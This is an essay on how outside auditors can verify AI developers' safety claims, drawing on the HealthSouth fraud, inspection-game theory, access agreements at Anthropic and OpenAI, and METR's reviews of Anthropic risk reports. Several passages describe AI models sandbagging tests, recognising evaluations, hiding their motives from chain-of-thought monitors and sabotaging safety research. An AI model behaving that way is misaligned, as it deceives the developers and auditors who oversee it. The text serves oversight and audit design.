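Sampling formulas are designed for accidental errors. They work only if every item has the same chance of selection and the auditor will recognise a wrong one, and a company with something to hide can interfere with both conditions. If it knows that the auditor checks only claims about hacking and biological weapons, it can put the false claim somewhere else, and the sample will miss it. It can also make records look right if it knows which ones the auditor reads.

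If the auditor selects claims at random, the company can't make a false claim less likely to be checked by choosing where to put it. But random selection doesn't help the auditor recognize that a convincing record is false.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish errors, which are unintentional, from fraud, which is intentional deception. Selective disclosure, in which a company shows the auditor only genuine records but leaves out the unfavourable ones, can be either. For example, staff at the developer that published only the lowest of its five hacking scores may be hiding the other four runs, or may sincerely believe that those runs were botched. After an honest error, staff will usually help find the cause. After selective disclosure, the missing records still exist, and an auditor who asks for every run may well get them. In a fraud, people may answer the same request with a lie or a forgery.

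### HealthSouth: false entries below the auditors' cutoff

HealthSouth, an American company that ran rehabilitation hospitals and clinics, inflated its profits from at least 1996 to 2002 to meet Wall Street analysts' expectations. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, according to CFO magazine. A court acquitted Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, of the fraud, but in 2007 the SEC announced that he had settled its civil case for $81 million.

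According to the SEC's 2003 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, HealthSouth overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion between 1999 and mid-2002. Each false dollar of profit needed a matching false entry elsewhere in the accounts, so the accountants invented assets at the company's facilities, which numbered more than 1,800. They knew that the outside auditor, Ernst & Young, questioned additions at a facility only above a certain dollar amount, so they kept the false additions below it. They also varied the amounts between facilities, because identical increases would have looked suspicious.

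The complaint doesn't give the cutoff, but according to EBSCO's *HealthSouth scandal*, most of the invented assets were valued under $5,000 because auditors rarely checked anything so small. By mid-2002, HealthSouth had overstated its property and equipment by about $1 billion, a third of the reported total, according to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. William T. Owens*. At $5,000 each, that would take 200,000 invented assets. That many is conceivable, since HealthSouth made as many as 126,000 false entries in a single quarter, by CFO's account of a talk by Weston Smith, another of the finance chiefs.

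Checking large items first makes sense when errors are accidental, because a large mistake usually does more harm than a small one. But someone who knows the size cutoff can hide any number of false entries by keeping each one below it. If auditors had instead sampled the reported property and equipment at random, with each dollar equally likely to be selected, ten draws would have had a 98% chance of including at least one false dollar.

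The auditors would still have had to recognise the item as false. During the audit of the 2000 accounts, they questioned one addition, and HealthSouth's accountants altered a real invoice from another facility to support it. When the auditors asked for lists of facilities' assets, the accountants reprinted the lists with the vague label "AP Summary" replaced by the name of a specific asset the facility did not have. An auditor who visited the facility and asked to see the asset could have exposed either trick.

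AI auditors are likely to use cutoffs too, since assessors who rerun a developer's tests already tend to focus on results close to a danger threshold. If a company knows that its auditor regrades only scores within ten points of a threshold of 50, it has a reason to report a score of 44 as 31. The auditor can keep the cutoff but should also regrade a random sample of the scores outside it.

### Inspection games

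Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, starting with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) includes auditing among the later applications. In the simplest version, the inspector and the company each choose a claim without seeing the other's choice. If the inspector always checks claim A, the company will falsify claim B. The inspector will then switch to B, and the company will move to A. Since no fixed choice is stable, the inspector's best plan is to choose at random which claim to check.

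In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) calculates how many passengers ticket inspectors in Munich need to check. A passenger has nothing to gain from dodging the fare once the chance of inspection times the fine equals the fare. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, the inspectors need to check 5% of passengers. The city's figures roughly satisfied this formula, yet its inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to the checks not being random, because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work.

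Auditors can select claims at random while giving some a higher chance of selection than others. Avenhaus points to research on arms control in which inspectors put more effort where there is more to gain from cheating. An AI auditor could likewise give the hacking claim a one-in-four chance of a full trace and the staff training claim a one-in-fifty chance, as long as every claim that would be worth falsifying has some chance.

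The auditor can also commit to a sampling plan before the developer acts. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that looks for employees snooping in patients' records. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each record and to a level of punishment, and an employee who knows the plan then decides what to do. Blocki and colleagues note that the auditor does better by committing first than in any equilibrium of the game where both sides choose at the same time, and that the plan doesn't depend on secrecy. So the auditor of an AI developer could publish the probability of checking each claim and keep secret only which claims are drawn.

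A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), models an auditor who has several inspections for a larger number of targets, but some inspectors lack the expertise or authority for some targets. An AI audit team could easily have this problem. If only one member can read security records, the company can work out that its security claims are the safest to falsify.

Blocki and colleagues assume that an auditor who picks the right target will find the violation, which is roughly true of a full trace but not of a light check. The more recent *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) still leaves noisy or partial verification to future work, so an auditor who relies on many unreliable checks has less theory to use.

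### When a false claim stops paying

A simple calculation can at least include the chance that the auditor misses a fault. Suppose the company gains something from a false claim, such as an earlier release, and keeps the gain even if the auditor catches it. The false claim doesn't pay if

chance of selection × chance of detection × penalty > gain

An auditor who traces two of 40 claims at random has a 5% chance of selecting any given claim. If a trace exposes a false claim 90% of the time, the auditor has a 4.5% chance of catching it, so the penalty must be more than about 22 times the gain to deter the company from making one. If the auditor instead checks all 40 lightly, and each check has only a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. In Avenhaus's version, the company also loses the gain if caught, which lowers the two figures to about 21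 and 9.

| Plan for 40 claims | Chance of catching a given false claim | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 2 (90% detection) | 4.5% | 22 |
| Check all 40 (10% detection) | 10% | 10 |
| Do both | 14% | 7 |
| Trace 5 (90% detection) | 11% | 9 |
| Check all 40 (4% detection) | 4% | 25 |

Small changes reverse the comparison. Tracing deters more if the auditor can do five traces, or if the light check catches fewer than 4.5% of false claims. The light check could easily be that weak if the company knows the auditor only compares scores.

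The comparison also depends on how long each method takes. A trace in this example is nine times as likely as a light check to expose a false claim, so for the same budget it deters more if it takes less than nine times as long. If a trace takes 24 hours and a light check is a one-hour screening, checking every claim deters more. Tracing deters more if a light check instead means spending four hours on one link, because a trace then takes only six times as long.

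Either method needs a large penalty to deter false claims. If a false claim brings a company $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed $2.2 billion with two traces or $1 billion with 40 light checks. A regulator might not have the power to impose that much, so part of the penalty would probably have to come from customers and investors who read the auditor's findings. Severe penalties can also do harm, and Blocki and colleagues give the example of a hospital where high fines make employees fearful and reduce productivity. And if an auditor sometimes accuses honest companies by mistake, as in another of Avenhaus's models, companies have less reason to be honest.

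The calculation applies better to a company deciding whether to start cheating than to one that already has. Smith wanted to leave HealthSouth in 2002, after reading that a new law carried sentences of up to 20 years. But his sudden resignation as finance chief would have alerted the authorities, so he stayed and certified the false accounts, and went to prosecutors only later.

### Who picks the claim, and when

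These odds hold only if the developer doesn't know which claims the auditor will trace. If it knows in advance, it can make sure that those two are true, and the chance of selecting a false claim falls from 5% to zero. The developer should therefore give the auditor a final list of claims and a copy of the records behind all of them before the auditor draws the two to trace.

If copying everything is impractical, the developer could instead give the auditor a cryptographic hash of each file before the sample is drawn. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, so the auditor can later check that the sampled files haven't changed. A hash can't show that a file was genuine to begin with, but it would expose the sort of alteration that HealthSouth's accountants made after the auditors asked a question.

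The developer may propose the claim to be traced, perhaps because the records for it are in good order or contain fewer secrets. Honest and dishonest developers would both propose a claim they can prove, so a clean result is about equally likely from either and is almost no evidence about the other 39 claims. It does support the traced claim, and the trace can show both sides how long the work takes, so letting the developer choose is a reasonable way to try out a method. The auditor should still publish who chose the claim.

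A developer with good reasons to protect some records could remove a few claims from the list before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor could then publish how many were removed and why, so readers would know where the gap is. According to CFO magazine, HealthSouth's management let internal auditors see the figures from individual facilities but not the consolidated accounts, where head office could change the totals.

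### Forged records and staged compliance

Tracing one claim in depth has its clearest advantage against forged records. An auditor who lightly checked HealthSouth's altered invoice would have seen that it was for about the right amount. An auditor who traced it further could have asked the supplier where it had delivered the equipment, or noticed that another facility had recorded the same purchase.

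Even a careful trace can fail if it stops too early. According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Angela C. Ayers*, when auditors or potential buyers asked for the records of particular HealthSouth units, staff gave them versions with the false entries removed. An auditor who traced one unit's accounts would have found them consistent and free of the false entries. To see the fraud, the auditor would have had to compare those accounts with the figures for the same unit in the company's consolidated books. Similarly, an AI auditor who receives a clean set of transcripts has to check that those transcripts produced the published score.

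Staged compliance means following a rule because the auditor is watching. For example, a release committee might argue for an hour over the one release that the auditor attends, and approve the others by email. Following a single current release is a poor way to detect this, because everyone involved knows which release it is. The auditor would do better to pick a past release at random, or to skim the minutes for every release in the last two years, since two years of meetings are harder to stage than a single meeting. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections in the highest of their four grades of audit.

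A different weakness of light checks is that an auditor can mistake a written policy for a working one. HealthSouth had a confidential complaints hotline and a policy against retaliation, and an auditor with a checklist would have ticked both. Following one complaint to its end would have shown that the compliance director couldn't open the documents needed to investigate it.

### Finding what no claim mentions

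If the auditor starts from the published claims, both tracing one claim and checking many can miss what the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at moderate assurance, the second of their grades, to catch negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas that auditors examine. They do not expect it to catch problems in unsampled systems or processes, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, "shadow" systems, or sophisticated fraud. Auditors at this grade assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Auditors who check more claims, or check them more deeply, still rely on the second assumption.

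Brundage and colleagues suggest taking random samples of logs, among other methods, to look for omissions. An auditor could draw jobs at random from the log of a company's computing cluster and ask which model and which documented purpose each one served. The chance of finding an undisclosed training run depends on how the auditor draws the sample. If the run is one job in a thousand, a random sample of 59 jobs has only a 6% chance of including it. But if that run used 5% of all the computing time, and the auditor samples hours of computing time with equal probability instead of jobs, 59 draws have a 95% chance of hitting it.

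This only works if the log is complete, which is one reason for compute accounting. Brundage and colleagues use this term for systematically tracking computing power to confirm that the company used it as described and to reduce uncertainty about undisclosed runs. Here too, the auditor could compare the log with a cloud provider's bills. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically hard to do well and expect auditors at the lower grades to take claims about computing largely on trust. Compute accounting is also a poor way to find hidden tests, which usually need far less computing power than training a model and are easier to find in the test software's log.

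Employees may know things that aren't in any log. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and rewards for those who report hidden information. But even a well-informed report may achieve little, as happened at HealthSouth. In 1999 Diana Henze, who worked in the company's finance department, told the compliance director, Kelly Cullison, about suspicious entries and explained which computer searches would find them. Cullison testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that the searches turned up large sums, but that she had no access to the supporting documents. Her supervisor later told her that the case was closed.

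Ernst & Young had warnings too. Michael Vines, a former employee who had worked on HealthSouth's asset records, contacted the firm with allegations of fraud, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004). The committee also said it had a memo showing that warnings had reached the auditors about five years before the investigation, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Cites Warnings on HealthSouth*. The fraud continued until finance executives went to the authorities.

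A tip can show an auditor exactly where to look, which makes a full trace far more productive than one chosen at random. But the auditor must be free to open the records it points to, and needs some hours in reserve to do so. Tips should also reach the auditor without passing through the managers they may concern. Henze testified that Owens, then the controller, told her she had been passed over for a promotion because she had refused to go along with the fraud.

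## How limits on access constrain each method

Random sampling protects the auditor only if they are allowed to open every record drawn. The developer holds nearly all of the records behind its claims and decides which ones outsiders can see. If it refuses to share a record, a depth-first auditor can't finish tracing the claim. A breadth-first auditor can replace that record with another, but the sample then contains only records the developer was willing to show.

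### What each kind of access opens

The narrowest access is to the model alone. With query-only access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer could. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes deeper access, in which evaluators may get versions saved before release or "helpful-only" versions that answer even harmful requests. Some also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This can expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it detects a test. An auditor with the full weights can also retrain the model or study its internal workings.

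None of this shows what the company did, such as whether it ran the hacking test five times. The auditor needs access to records and people to find that out.

| Kind of access | What it opens in the hacking claim |
|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | None of the six links, though the auditor can rerun the tasks and compare scores |
| Versions without safeguards, raw chains of thought | Part of the test configuration: whether refusals or sandbagging lowered the score |
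| Weights of saved versions | Identity of the model tested, if the auditor gets both the tested and the released version |
| Policies, safety cases, private risk reports | Threshold definition and reported score |
| Test logs, transcripts, configuration files | Transcripts, configuration, the version tested, and any unpublished runs |
| Minutes and sign-offs | Release decision record |
| Staff interviews | No link by themselves, but staff can explain records and mention missing ones |
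| Internal messages | What staff knew before the release, and why they set the threshold at 50 |

An auditor who could have only one of these should probably ask for the test logs and the files that go with them, which would let the auditor check three links and find the four unpublished runs. Even so, a full trace of the hacking claim needs at least three kinds of access, and different people at the company may have to approve each one.

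Access to records can also be useful without access to the model. In 2025 OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if somebody retrained it to cause harm. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and test results but didn't repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment to do so. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their comments.

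### Four grades of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four grades, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), tie the confidence an audit can give to the access behind it.

| Grade | What the auditor does | What the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Relies heavily on information from the company, mostly about one system | Properties of that system, if the company's information is right |
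| AAL-2, moderate | Sees more non-public information, samples logs and decision records, reruns some tests | Negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas examined, but not hidden training runs or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Takes less for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | More than AAL-2, but it cannot rule out significant deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Adds stronger checks, such as unannounced inspections | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant |

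The estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 is for AAL-1. Higher grades would presumably cost more, since the auditor examines more of the company and accepts less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

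Depth and breadth both increase along this scale, but a developer can easily grant one without the other. It might open every record of a single training run and nothing else. The auditor could then trace claims about that run as thoroughly as an AAL-3 auditor could, but would know less about the rest of the company than an AAL-1 auditor who had read a general risk report. Because a single grade would describe that audit badly, the auditor could instead publish a list of the models and types of record they could open.

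Some records are too sensitive to hand over but can still be checked. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing them to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise them. Either method might let the auditor continue a trace that would otherwise stop. But an auditor who relies on a summary has to trust whoever set up the AI system, and the summary could easily omit the date or version number that exposes a mismatch.

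### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff get company hardware, workspace, and internal tools on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

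Two reviews of the same Anthropic risk report, published about two weeks apart, show the change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR had set out these disclosure rights on 14 October in a statement of its approach to risk assessment. METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments.

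On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that will work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing or internal use |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed |
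| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

These assignments are narrow, and some are deep. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to saved model versions, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems, as well as conversations with researchers, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will assess the claims over four months. That is a lot of time for four claims, so the assignment is close to depth-first sampling.

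Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. An auditor with the same access could probably check the hacking claim's threshold, score and transcripts, and perhaps the configuration. The terms do not mention release decisions, so the auditor might not be able to trace the claim that far. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

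In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

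### Redaction, delay and conversations with staff

An auditor may be free to read a record but not to publish what it contains. In November 2025, OpenAI's published sample contract terms required assessors to get its written approval before publishing and treated the contract terms themselves as confidential. The 2026 agreements are more open. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

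Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Even if Transluce avoids portfolio blindness in its own work, it could therefore be unable to warn the public about a risky internal model. To make such limits visible, it will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate.

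Redaction does more harm to a full trace than to a set of light checks. An auditor can report that 58 of 60 scores matched and give away almost nothing. A trace persuades outsiders through details such as dates, version numbers and the contents of transcripts, and a developer may have good reasons to hide some of them. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After such redactions, the auditor turns private facts into a public conclusion, and readers have to trust the auditor's judgement. Buck Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult.

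Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. The methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control are unsettled, and companies rarely make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Her objection is stronger for claims like "our model is not deceptive", where two competent auditors could read the same records and disagree, than for questions of fact, such as whether the tested version is the released one. An auditor who expects heavy redaction therefore has some reason to trace factual claims, because readers lose less when the details are redacted.

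Companies also want time before publication. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay a report, and its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security hole, but Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. A delayed report on the hacking score could describe a model that the company has already replaced.

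The rules on interviews may matter most for the choice of method. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that Apollo can ask to speak to more people, but must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its staff. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say if OpenAI declines to attest.

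An attestation of this kind is a representation, a formal statement from the company that the auditor passes on without checking it. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team ran the hacking test five times. A depth-first auditor with access to the test log can find the other four runs and publish them without any attestation. A breadth-first auditor who has an hour per claim and fills the gaps with short conversations would need OpenAI's agreement for much of the report.

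### What a closed record does to each method

Suppose the developer with 60 claims and 360 links refuses to open 36 links, a tenth of the total. The number of claims a depth-first auditor can finish depends on how those links are distributed. If they are all the links in six claims, perhaps about one secret project, the other 54 claims are fully open, and an auditor who picks ten claims at random can expect to finish nine. If the developer instead closes one link in each of 36 claims, only 24 claims are fully open, and the auditor can expect to finish four of the ten.

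The difference hardly affects the breadth-first auditor, who has time to check only 60 links and has 324 open in both cases. But if all 324 were sound, six claims could still be false in one case and 36 in the other. If a company closed every release decision record, the depth-first auditor could not finish tracing any claim. The breadth-first auditor could still check 60 other links and report that all were sound, even though managers might have approved every model before seeing its results.

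The damage is greater if the company tends to refuse access to records that would embarrass it. Suppose 5% of links are bad, and the company refuses access to 80% of the bad ones but only 10% of the sound ones. Only about 1% of the links left open are then bad. A breadth-first auditor who replaces each refused link with an open one will report an error rate about a quarter of the true one, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure look more precise. The auditor should instead keep the refused links in the sample and report them separately. In a sample of 60, the auditor might then report that 52 links were sound and the company refused to open the other eight, which is much less reassuring than a report of 60 links checked and no faults found.

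Depth-first auditors can introduce the same bias if they drop any claim they can't finish and choose another. With these refusal rates, an auditor has a 53% chance of getting access to all six links of a sound claim (0.9^6), but only a 12% chance for a claim with one bad link. The finished traces would therefore come mostly from sound claims. An auditor who stays with the original claims finishes fewer traces but can report exactly where each one stopped.

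When a company withholds one piece of evidence, an auditor can sometimes substitute another. If the company won't provide the weights to prove which version it tested, the auditor might compare the model's answers with the old transcripts, or confirm the version through the test log. A depth-first auditor is better placed to find a substitute because they already know the rest of the evidence behind the claim. They should still report the substitution, since similar answers are weaker proof than identical weights.

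### When a company withholds evidence

Financial auditing standards cover what auditors should do when their access is limited. Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence on one significant matter gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for that matter. If the gap could affect the accounts too widely for an exception to cover, the auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion, which draws no conclusion about the accounts. When managers impose the restriction, the auditor first asks them to lift it. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence, and may have to resign if the gap is serious enough. Under the American standard, AS 3105, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if restrictions imposed by the client significantly limit their work.

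An auditor of the AI developer could follow the same pattern. If the company withheld only the release record for the hacking claim, the auditor could report that the score was accurate but that they could not confirm who had relied on it. If it withheld the release records for every model, the auditor should decline to conclude whether the company follows its own release policy. Transluce can already take such a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

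An auditor who can't get most of the evidence issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion on the accounts, because saying they are wrong would require evidence that they are. The sampling standards are stricter about single items, and count a payment as an error if the auditor can't obtain its documents or a substitute for them. The two rules fit together reasonably well. The disclaimer avoids a guess about the accounts as a whole, and counting missing items as errors keeps a company from improving its error rate by losing documents.

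The penalty for a disclaimer also differs between the two fields. A listed company that can't get a proper opinion on its accounts may be in breach of securities law, so its managers have a strong reason to give auditors the records they need. An AI developer whose voluntary assessor declines to reach a conclusion may suffer little more than brief bad publicity. That is the best reason for AI auditors to consider going beyond a disclaimer and treating a refusal to share a record as a sign that the record is bad.

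Shlegeris describes this as a choice between incentives and calibration. If assessors make their best guess about whatever they can't see, a company doing worse than they guess is better off hiding it. If they give bad scores for secrecy, companies have a reason to disclose more, but outsiders can no longer take the scores at face value. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. A developer can exploit such low scores by telling its staff, who know more than the assessor, that the assessor has no idea what is going on.

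How much a refusal should worry an auditor depends on how often an honest company would refuse the same request. With the refusal rates above, the chance that a link is bad rises from 5% to about 30% when the company refuses to open it. But if the company refused to open 40% of sound links, because that type of record is full of trade secrets, the chance would rise only to about 10%. A refusal to share training data is therefore weak evidence of a problem, while a refusal to show the date on a release sign-off is more suspicious because the date is of almost no use to competitors.

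A refusal is also weaker evidence about a whole claim than about a single link. At the same rates, 47% of completely sound claims would have at least one closed link, compared with 88% of claims with one bad link. A depth-first auditor who treated every interrupted trace as a failure would reject nearly half of the sound claims.

Auditors can avoid most of this dilemma by publishing both an estimate of whether a claim is true and a separate grade that only verified claims can earn. For the hacking claim, an auditor could also report that five links were sound, that the company refused to show the sixth, and what reason it gave. Customers and regulators could then decide how much to penalise the refusal. The company would have a reason to disclose the record, and the auditor would not have to claim to know what it contains.

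An auditor may still hesitate to publish a company's refusal if the company can end the arrangement. METR takes no payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs developers to give it access. Shlegeris has noted that Redwood Research is less exposed because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with AI companies. Evaluators who do depend on them benefit from securing the right to publish refusals before the work begins, as Transluce did, because a company can less easily object to a disclosure it has already agreed to.

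## What in-depth pilot assessments found

According to METR's *Updates*, METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026 that each traced a single Anthropic argument about risk to its evidence. Each review covered a risk report or a section of one. Anthropic had already written out its main claims and the narrower claims supporting them, so METR could ask what supported a particular step without having to reconstruct the argument. In November METR also published a much longer investigation of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

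In four of the five reviews, METR did the following.

| Review published | Anthropic's claim | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed, with doubts about two supporting claims |
| March 2026 | The same risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but not on the evidence Anthropic gave |
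| November 2026 | The same kind of risk from the models of July 2026 is low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

The remaining review, from October 2026, was a much lighter reading.

### The 2025 sabotage review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models might act on aims nobody gave them and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report partly as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. Their argument covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting the data used to train its successors. It also relied on three general claims about Opus 4: that it is unreliable at highly complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

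For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of its teams. Anthropic also shared sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for acting autonomously. The review took about two months.

METR also sent Anthropic ten assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one and explain why. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests. The answers were representations, so METR tried to make them harder to get wrong. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and asked to interview employees who had not read them, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let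 METR approach other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies.

The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had reasoned that signs of bad intentions would probably show in Opus 4's chain of thought. The chain of thought is weaker evidence if training gave the model a reason to make its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first said there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the amount might not have been negligible. There had been a miscommunication inside the company, and Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

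METR found the error by asking Anthropic to show the basis for its answer. There is no sign that anyone lied. An auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic had answered the question would have recorded "negligible" and missed the error. Comparing two documents would not have revealed it either if both contained the same mistake.

METR's other main objections concerned the reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with a strategy for hiding its motives would have to work it out in writing, where monitors might see it. METR thought that a model could learn in training to hide its motives without ever writing out a strategy. It also thought that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. Anthropic also had not explained how it decided that some kinds of sabotage, such as interfering with safety research,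 would be complex. This was a serious gap because the argument depended on Opus 4 being bad at complex tasks. An auditor could have authenticated every document behind the report without noticing that this step had no support.

METR graded 16 claims, agreeing with 14 and "mostly" agreeing with the other two. An early draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the issues in the draft, though some in the final version were new. These fixes improved the risk report, but readers could see only the corrected version. For two of its 2026 reviews, METR published separate assessments of the original and revised reports and told readers to rely on the assessment of the original. Other auditors should do the same, because a company's first attempt is better evidence of how carefully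 it normally works.

METR did not trace every claim back to its underlying evidence. To show that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over an earlier model, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the estimate and received some details, but could not directly verify it. METR has acknowledged that its method in this review would not withstand a developer trying to game it. The documents and answers came from Anthropic, and one interview is a weak check on them.

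### Two arguments about Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a version of the report with five passages that were missing from the public version. METR also used outside research and its own measurements of the model, including preliminary results from several unreleased tests.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to show whether the model behaves as its developers intend. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which made METR suspect it had missed more. METR could notice these gaps only by looking at evidence from outside the assessment.

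The review published in May covered a different claim about the same model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. This argument relied on non-public evidence, which METR lists as internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. Anthropic shared some of this evidence with METR, which also used material from earlier work with the company.

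METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR therefore considered the results little evidence either way about the overall risk.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This probably made little difference to the strength of the evidence. Suppose a survey asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. With 19 "no" answers, the discovery sampling formula gives an upper limit of about 15% on the share of staff who would say yes. Counting the blank as a twentieth "no" lowers the limit to 14%. Both limits are too high to be reassuring,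 and both depend on the people who say no being right. The miscount is more worrying because it suggests that nobody had carefully compared the summary with the answers.

METR's objection to the argument itself was more important. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research before then, and that might also be dangerous. No check of the survey would have exposed this omission, because even a perfect survey would have addressed only part of the risk.

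If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR would also have been less confident in its March review if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

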